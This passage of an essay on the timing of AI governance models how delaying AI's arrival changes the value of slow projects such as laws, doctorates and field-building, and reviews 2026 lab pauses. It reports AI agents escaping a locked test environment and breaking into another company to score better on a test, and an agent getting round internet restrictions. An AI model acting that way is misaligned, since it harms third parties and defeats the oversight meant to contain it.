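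The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes this trade-off without recommending a policy.

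Some advocates of early laws reply that waiting won't make the rules easier to target, because the technology is changing faster each year. They also argue that a law that becomes obsolete in 2030 will still have protected people until then. Both points seem right for rules that impose little burden and are easy to adjust, such as incident reporting. They are less persuasive for a rule that would do serious harm if it were wrong. Still, passing an unnecessary law is a less serious error than failing to pass a necessary one, because a legislature can repeal a pointless audit requirement but nobody can pass the missing law after a misaligned system has taken control.

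### Conditional commitments

Companies and legislatures can act on incomplete evidence by deciding now on duties that take effect later. In a conditional commitment, they agree that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, particular safeguards must be in place before anyone continues to train or release it. If the ability never appears, the commitment imposes little burden. If it does appear, they have already decided how to respond, and the remaining delay is mostly the time needed to run the test and put the safeguards in place.

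According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary. Many of the frameworks contain commitments of this kind. A company can easily withdraw one just as it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

A law would be harder to withdraw, and in November Anthropic's chief executive proposed one that contains such a condition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation covering the companies with the most advanced models. Under the last principle, regulators could block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds and would leave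 them to a qualified agency.

The hard part is choosing those values before knowing exactly what danger looks like, so a smaller version of Collingridge's first problem remains. The tests also have to detect the ability even if a model is trying to hide it. And companies may satisfy the wording of a duty while avoiding its purpose. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy.

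### What a delay does for everything else

Everything so far has taken the arrival date as given. Work that delays arrival is a special case, because it raises the survival probability of every other project. If a measure delays arrival by D years, a project with a lag of L years succeeds whenever AI would otherwise have arrived after year L − D, so

new survival probability = S(L − D), or 100% if L is no longer than D

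At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, a six-year project has a 55 per cent chance of finishing in time. Delaying the onset of the hazard by two years raises that to 67 per cent, the same as for a four-year project without the delay.

| Payoff lag | Chance of finishing in time | With a two-year delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 3 years | 74% | 90% | 16 points |
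| 6 years | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| 10 years | 37% | 45% | 8 points |

At a constant hazard rate, the delay makes every project with a lag of more than two years about 22 per cent more valuable. This applies to slow technical research as well as treaties, so it doesn't favour either field. It does slightly reduce the advantage of quick work. An eight-year project has to do 1.8 times as much good as a one-year project to be the better choice, compared with twice as much without the delay.

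The measure that causes the delay does not have to take effect immediately. For the six-year project, a two-year delay is just as useful if it begins in year four as if it begins tomorrow, because it only needs to postpone arrivals between years four and six. If the delay begins in year five, the project's chance is 61 per cent, and a delay that begins after year six does not help. Campaigners therefore have a few years to secure a slowdown, but they have less time if the project is due sooner.

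The value of extra time depends on what people can do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks that current models are a "gold mine" of evidence, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. This is a good argument for slowing down late if the purpose is alignment research. Treaty negotiators, however, can use an extra year at any point before their deadline.

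### What a delay would cost

Delaying AI leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that well-behaved AI might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs these dangers against the benefit of more safety research. It separates risks that accumulate every year, such as nuclear war, from the single large risk of creating superintelligent AI. As a rough guess, it puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50 per cent if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by one percentage point.

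The risks that accumulate during a delay look small compared with the assumed benefit of a year's research. The paper uses Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which are about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. At those rates, a one-year delay would add roughly 0.002 percentage points of risk in total. According to the paper, other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are a better reason to hurry. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century, or about 0.03 percentage points a year if spread evenly. That is still only about a thirtieth of the assumed benefit.

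So the conclusion depends mainly on the one-point guess. If alignment research makes no progress during the delay, even a small added risk is too much. Companies could also keep building computing capacity during the slowdown and then make a sudden leap when it ends (a "hardware overhang"). This would leave less time to react to each new danger, so a delay that didn't restrict chip purchases might be worth much less than the table implies.

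The lost benefits are a more serious objection for people who don't expect catastrophe. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million people now alive in expectation, more than AI could save that year even if it prevented every death from the day it arrived. At half a point, the delay would save about 40 million, and AI might save more. In practice AI would prevent only some deaths, and gradually, so the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay is probably well below half a point. But somebody who thinks another year would reduce the risk by only a hundredth of a point has good reason to oppose a delay.

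### How quickly did anyone slow down in 2026?

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI revealed its agents' role on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that one pause, in training meant to prepare models for release, lasted two weeks. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got round its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported.

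A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Reece (2026) quotes their argument that society may need "the option to buy time". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't call for a stop or a pause.

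Amodei went further on 12 September and called for companies to slow down. He proposed that they give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Altman promised to do the same, and by mid-October, only about a month later, researchers from METR had this kind of access at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). However, thezvi says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

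On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei, its CEO, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said the training delay had already helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, so even six weeks was long enough to be useful. Diario TI notes that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

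| Step in 2026 | Kind of measure | Does it force anyone to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Statement | No |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to September | Company decision | No, OpenAI chose when to resume |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Statement, with a voluntary promise on evaluators | No |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary agreement | No |
| US–China incident hotline, September | Agreement between governments | No |
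| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, November | Company decision | No, Anthropic can change both |
| Bill to ban superintelligence | Proposed law | Only if it passes |

Statements took days, and company measures took days to months. By early December, more than four months after the breach became public, no American law required any company to slow down. By contrast, Kefauver's bill passed within three months of the thalidomide report.

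Kingdon's streams help explain the difference. There was a shock, but the politics were against a slowdown. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A proposal wasn't ready either. The employees were asking for tools that nobody had finished building. Amodei published his principles four months after the breach, as an "early outline" without thresholds, so it isn't clear what Trump could have signed if he had agreed in August.

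The letter makes more sense as preparation for a later opportunity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The next opportunity may come soon, as Punto Informatico suggests that a law is more likely under the newly elected Congress, which has a Democratic majority, though Trump could veto it.

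### Competitors who don't slow down

Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Slowing down alone also gains little time. If the leader stops for two years and its nearest rival is six months behind, arrival is delayed by at most six months, which would raise a six-year project's chance from 55 to about 58 per cent. Even if Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed arrival by the full six weeks, it would add only about half a percentage point to that chance.

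Companies therefore need to slow down together, and each needs to know that the others are slowing down. Evaluators inside the companies could verify this. Agreements between competitors may be illegal without government support, as Amodei acknowledges. He wants companies to set standards while legislation is still under way. His reason, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly."

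Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially when the company calling for restraint is winning. A common speed limit could protect the leader's position even if everyone involved is sincere. This is a reason for public authorities to set the limit, and Amodei himself says self-regulation isn't enough.

China is harder to deal with, because no American law can bind its companies. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He favours a slower pace combined with tighter chip controls. thezvi thinks this objection is weaker than Amodei suggests, given the size of the American lead and the other ways of restraining China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei would still object, his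 real disagreement with people who want a pause is about how dangerous AI is, which better verification wouldn't resolve.

Others think slowing AI down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law banning AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban would give slow governance projects far more time than a two-year delay, but it would also give up far more of AI's benefits and would have to last through many changes of government.

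### Should more people work on gaining time?

One reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that the field does too much alignment research and too little to delay AI's arrival. The commenter reasoned that if AI is close, researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time, which makes further alignment research look less promising and extra time more valuable. They leaned towards thinking a pause is best even if AI isn't close, but accepted that it also matters how achievable each goal is.

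A rough calculation shows how achievable a delay would have to be to be worth pursuing. A two-year delay makes slow projects 22 per cent more valuable, so a 5 per cent chance of securing one is worth about 1.1 per cent of those projects' expected value. If all of the roughly 1,100 people in the informal count of the field for 2025 worked on projects with lags longer than two years, a campaign with that chance of success would be worth the work of about a dozen average people, before counting the costs of a delay or its other benefits. The commenter would be right if a dozen people could create that chance, but if it took several hundred, most of them would do better to stay with their current projects.

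While governments are unreceptive, one more campaigner probably has very little chance of securing a slowdown soon. Preparing for a slowdown is a better use of most people's time. Somebody has to work out which capabilities should trigger a limit, how inspectors would detect a company that cheats, and what an agency could enforce under powers it already has. Much of this work is technical, and some of it would be useful even without a slowdown, since audits and incident reports depend on the same measurements.

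## Which other slow investments face the same choice?

Like treaties and laws, training researchers, founding new fields, building movements, supporting junior politicians and saving money may pay off too late. People who do these things give up some good now in the hope of doing more later. If advanced AI arrives early, it will hurt some of these plans far more than others, and how long they take to pay off explains only part of the difference.

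### Training students and researchers

Short training programmes for early-career safety researchers last a few months, while a doctorate usually takes five to seven years in the United States and three to four in Britain. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, a student has a 55 per cent chance of finishing a six-year doctorate before transformative AI arrives, and a 70 per cent chance of finishing a three-and-a-half-year one. But a doctoral student can publish useful work in the second year, or leave early for a good job, so what the student risks losing is mainly the benefits of the degree itself, such as access to posts that require it.

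Recruiting students takes longer to pay off because they still need training. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), people often first heard about effective altruism (a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) several years before they answered the movement's survey, and took longer to call themselves highly engaged. A seventeen-year-old recruit also has to finish school and university. Forethought therefore thinks outreach to school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens by 2035 or 2045.

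A more hopeful figure comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and courses. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) counted about 2,700 people who held a high-impact job in 2025 and had taken part in CEA's programmes in the previous three years, up from 2,250 in 2024. They think the 2025 figure mostly reflects the programmes of 2023 and 2024, which implies a lag of a year or two. However, the count misses anyone who took part once and needed more than three years to find such a job, so it would suggest a short lag even if most people took five years. In addition, about 30 per cent of the growth came from professionals who already had these jobs when they first came to CEA.

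Trainers can shorten the lag by choosing people who already have influence. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes how the legal scholar Henry Manne spread the economic analysis of law. He set up fellowships that helped economics students get law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts. He also organised economics courses for federal judges, and 40 per cent of them had attended one by 1990. A judge could apply what the course taught in the next case, whereas a fellow had to finish a degree and find a job first. A short course for officials who already regulate AI would have the same advantage.

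### When does growth make up for the risk?

Growth was one of Ord's reasons in 2014 for starting early, but it has to outpace the risk that AI arrives first. If a movement grows at a yearly rate g for T years before anyone puts it to use, and the hazard rate is h, its expected usable size compared with today is

(1 + g)^T × e^(−h × T)

A movement that grows 20 per cent a year is about 2.5 times as large after five years. At an annual hazard rate of 10 per cent, it has a 61 per cent chance of lasting that long, so waiting five years multiplies its expected resources by about 1.5.

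| Yearly growth | Hazard rate 5% | Hazard rate 10% | Hazard rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 1.94 | 1.51 | 0.92 |
| 25% | 2.38 | 1.85 | 1.12 |

Waiting loses whenever growth is below the hazard rate, and loses slightly when the two are equal, because the formula adds growth once a year but applies the hazard continuously. Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years corresponds to a hazard rate of about 4.5 per cent, while Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast implied about 17 per cent from 2029 to 2033. For a movement growing 15 per cent a year, waiting would therefore be worthwhile on Ord's forecast, but not in those four years on Kokotajlo's.

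Even a result well above 1 can be misleading, because new recruits are rarely useful immediately. Suppose a programme makes a movement grow by 20 per cent a year, and recruits need three years to become useful. After five years, only those who joined in the first two can contribute, so the useful part of the movement is 1.44 times its original size. Multiplying by the 61 per cent chance of getting that far gives 0.87, which is a loss.

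Movements also have diminishing returns as they grow. If the good a movement does rises with the square root of its size, 2.5 times as many people do only about 1.6 times as much good, and the expected result is 0.96. The formula works best for a movement that is short of people, has work ready for them and can train them quickly.

### How fast has effective altruism grown?

Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 per cent a year and thinks a similar pace for another 10 to 20 years is "not implausible". That range is too wide to settle whether waiting is better. At an annual hazard rate of 10 per cent, waiting five years slightly reduces expected resources if growth is 10 per cent, but nearly doubles them if growth is 25 per cent. Over twenty years, 10 per cent growth multiplies a movement by about 7, and 25 per cent by about 87.

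The forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, gives the figures behind the range, which come from 80,000 Hours estimates that 80,000 Hours itself called "extremely rough". The note gives growth in the number of people as 10 to 20 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020. 80,000 Hours gave that rate only for 2018 to 2020, with faster growth before that, and thought there was a reasonable chance that the number hadn't grown in 2020. The note also gives growth of 24 per cent a year in the money committed by donors, excluding FTX. That rate treats the rise from 2015 to 2021 as five years of growth. Over six years, it is about 20 per cent.

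Growth since then has been uneven. *Estimating EA growth rates MCF memo 1* combined figures from 14 projects. Activity among the most involved people, such as attending conferences and applying for grants, grew by 61 per cent in 2022. For 2023, with data only up to August, the memo projected growth of just 8 per cent in this activity and a 28 per cent fall in new pledges to give. Li and colleagues report that engagement with CEA's programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. If the declines were 10 per cent a year, which is a guess, a 25 per cent rise only returned engagement to its 2022 level. CEA's growth target for 2026 is 10 to 15 per cent.

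A bad year isn't a reliable guide either. Rethink Priorities' *Is EA growing?* warned, based on 2018 figures, that the movement might be approaching a plateau, but the boom of 2022 followed. For planning, it would be safer to assume growth of about 10 per cent with large swings than a steady 20 per cent.

The AI safety field has grown faster. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the source of the informal count of about 1,100 people, estimates that since 2010 technical staff have grown by 21 per cent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 per cent. It assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff. Its author acknowledges that this makes the early counts too high, which would understate growth. Any groups missing from the early years would cause growth to be overstated. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, these growth rates favour investing in growth,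 provided that new staff become useful quickly and there is good work for them to do.

### Founding a research field

New academic fields have usually taken more than a decade to change what people do. Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods of building a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. In his most detailed case, bioethics, funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did.

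The bioethicists were also lucky that American doctors' associations had largely abandoned the subject, which left courts and government commissions with few other experts to consult. In Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority, bioethicists gained much less influence. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, took more than forty years to go from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 to dominating American and British policy around 1980. It had help from an economic crisis and from businesses that stood to profit.

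AI governance has moved faster than either. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field by about 2016, and he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. Two other research organisations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, followed in 2019. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in late 2023, about seven years after Dafoe started. By then they had a small body of specialists to consult and hire. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

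Dafoe and his colleagues can't take credit for all of this. ChatGPT made politicians care about AI, and groups with other concerns, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, appeared at about the same time as his centre. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when the field was still tiny. Some kind of AI governance would exist today without Dafoe, so he probably added several years of preparation and a greater focus on the most advanced systems. Those years were valuable because the policy window opened in 2023. If transformative AI had arrived in 2020, the field would have consisted of some papers and a few dozen researchers whom few governments had consulted.

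Like Ord's other examples, AI governance has a survivorship problem, since people cite it because it succeeded. Muehlhauser, however, includes two fields that stayed small, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Companies have preserved only about 250 people since cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) began in the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology, the idea of machines that build objects atom by atom, has had advocates since the mid-1980s but has attracted little funding. In both fields, advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then kept them out. Muehlhauser was unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may not be feasible.

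But he picked his cases partly because good histories of them were available, and historians rarely write about fields that fail early. The list of AI safety organisations seems to have the same gap. It marks only 3 of 70 technical groups as closed, a suspiciously low failure rate for such a young field. Other groups probably closed without leaving enough of a record to be counted.

The history of AI governance shows that a field can become useful to governments in seven years, but not how often this happens, and the odds matter as much as the lag. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, a seven-year lag halves the expected value of a new field. If only one attempt in five succeeds, a new attempt is worth a tenth of what a successful field would be worth without the lag.

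### Supporting junior politicians

Election results can affect a district's representation for decades, but much of the effect comes early. *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2015) applied the referendum study's method to Republicans' narrow wins and losses in congressional elections from 1946 to 2010 and state legislative elections from 1972 to 2010.

In the House of Representatives, a narrow Republican win made the district's member 39.1 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in the first two-year term. The difference fell to 16.7 points in the second term and 11.1 in the third, and was still 2.8 points in years eleven and twelve. In the Senate, where terms last six years, the difference started at 42.6 points and was 8.4 points three decades later. The effects lasted longer when no incumbent was running, and faded faster in state legislatures with term limits.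 Both patterns suggest that the effects come mostly from individual politicians who keep winning re-election.

This is encouraging for a donor who worries that AI will arrive early. Of the total effect over the eight House terms in the study, 46 per cent falls in the first two years. At a hazard rate of 10 per cent, the donor can expect about 73 per cent of the total before AI arrives.

But the study doesn't cover promotion, which is the main reason Forethought gives for supporting candidates for junior office. If a state legislator needs eight years to reach an important national post, the chance of getting there before arrival is at most 45 per cent, even if the promotion is otherwise certain. The case for supporting such candidates is stronger where the junior office already has power over AI, as in California, where a state senator wrote SB 53.

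The voting figures also compare Republicans with Democrats. Two candidates from the same party may differ much less, though on AI they may differ more than their party labels suggest. The study found no sign that members changed how they voted over time to suit their districts, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who supports a candidate because of their views. But this isn't evidence about AI, which is so new that many politicians are still making up their minds.

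### Safety expertise in China

Forethought argues that building a strong AI safety community in China is worth more if AI arrives late, because the community will probably take a long time to build and China is more likely to be a leading developer by then.

The lag is hard to estimate, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives some dates. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, started in 2020, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance in 2024, and the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. The analysis lists only 23 staff across the three. Five years was enough to produce some institutions, but there is little evidence of how much they influence Chinese developers.

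Foreign money can't speed this up much, because Chinese universities, companies and ministries decide whom to hire and whom to listen to. A few people who know the subject and have contacts on both sides could still be useful soon. For example, the incident hotline that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 will work better if the people at each end understand what the other is reporting.

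### Saving money to spend later

Savings grow more slowly than a successful movement. At a return of 7 per cent a year and a hazard rate of 10 per cent, five years of saving reduces the expected value of a donation by 15 per cent. The loss is larger if other AI safety funding grows quickly in the meantime, because the best opportunities may already be funded. Saving makes more sense for a donor who can't find anything good to fund now, or who expects to learn a lot by waiting.

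In 2021, 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists were giving away just over 1 per cent of their committed capital a year, across all causes. The median view at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders was that they should give away 3 per cent. If the hazard rate is 10 per cent a year, AI has an even chance of arriving within seven years. In seven years, a funder who spends 1 per cent a year will have spent about 7 per cent of the money, and one who spends 3 per cent a year about 19 per cent. Those rates are very low for a fund meant to reduce risk before AI arrives, though they may suit global health charities.

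Savings can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. FTX, which later collapsed, accounted for $16.5 billion of the $46 billion in the 2021 estimate. 80,000 Hours had warned that the company's value could easily fall by 80 per cent. A saver should add risks like this to the hazard rate before comparing that rate with the return.

### What keeps its value if AI arrives early?

The table compares the main options. Most of the lags are rough estimates, and only the election figures come from a study designed to measure how long an effect lasts.

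| Investment | What produces the benefit | Typical lag | Can more effort shorten it? | What remains if AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training early-career researchers | Skills and contacts that lead to useful jobs | Months of training, then perhaps 1–2 years | Yes, by choosing experienced people | Work done so far, and skills usable in an emergency |
| Outreach to students | Future researchers and officials | Several years, more for school pupils | Only a little | Very little |
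| Doctorates | Research, expertise and a credential | 3–7 years | Partly, with a shorter degree | Papers and skills, but not the credential |
| Founding a research field | Experts and ideas that governments can use | 7–15 years or more | Partly, but outside events matter | A few specialists and early papers |
| Movement building | Recruits who bring in others | 1–2 years at best, with most growth later | Only a little | Members who can change what they work on |
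| Junior political candidates | Votes and bills, then higher office | Immediate for votes, perhaps 8 years for promotion | No, elections have fixed dates | Laws and votes so far |
| Safety expertise in China | Local researchers and advisers | At least 5 years | Only a little from abroad | Contacts that help in a crisis |
| Saving money | Investment returns and better information | As long as the donor waits | Yes, the donor can spend at any time | Money, if there is still time and someone to fund |

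A long lag does the least damage when an investment produces something useful every year and its people or money can move to another problem. A doctoral student who works on current models meets both conditions, and so does a legislator who already votes on AI bills. Savings meet only the second, and they may be hard to use quickly, because money can't buy an experienced organisation in the final few months.

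The plans that lose the most depend on reaching a threshold. A new field must gain enough standing for governments to consult it, and a politician waiting for higher office must reach it. Until then, most of the effort goes into preparation. A movement that spends nearly all its time recruiting has the same weakness, even if its growth rate is well above the hazard rate.

People can often redesign a slow plan to avoid some of this loss. An outreach programme could recruit engineers and civil servants in their thirties instead of school pupils. Someone founding a field could ask its first fellows to work on a test or a rule that a regulator needs this year. This would also show early whether anyone wants the field's advice.
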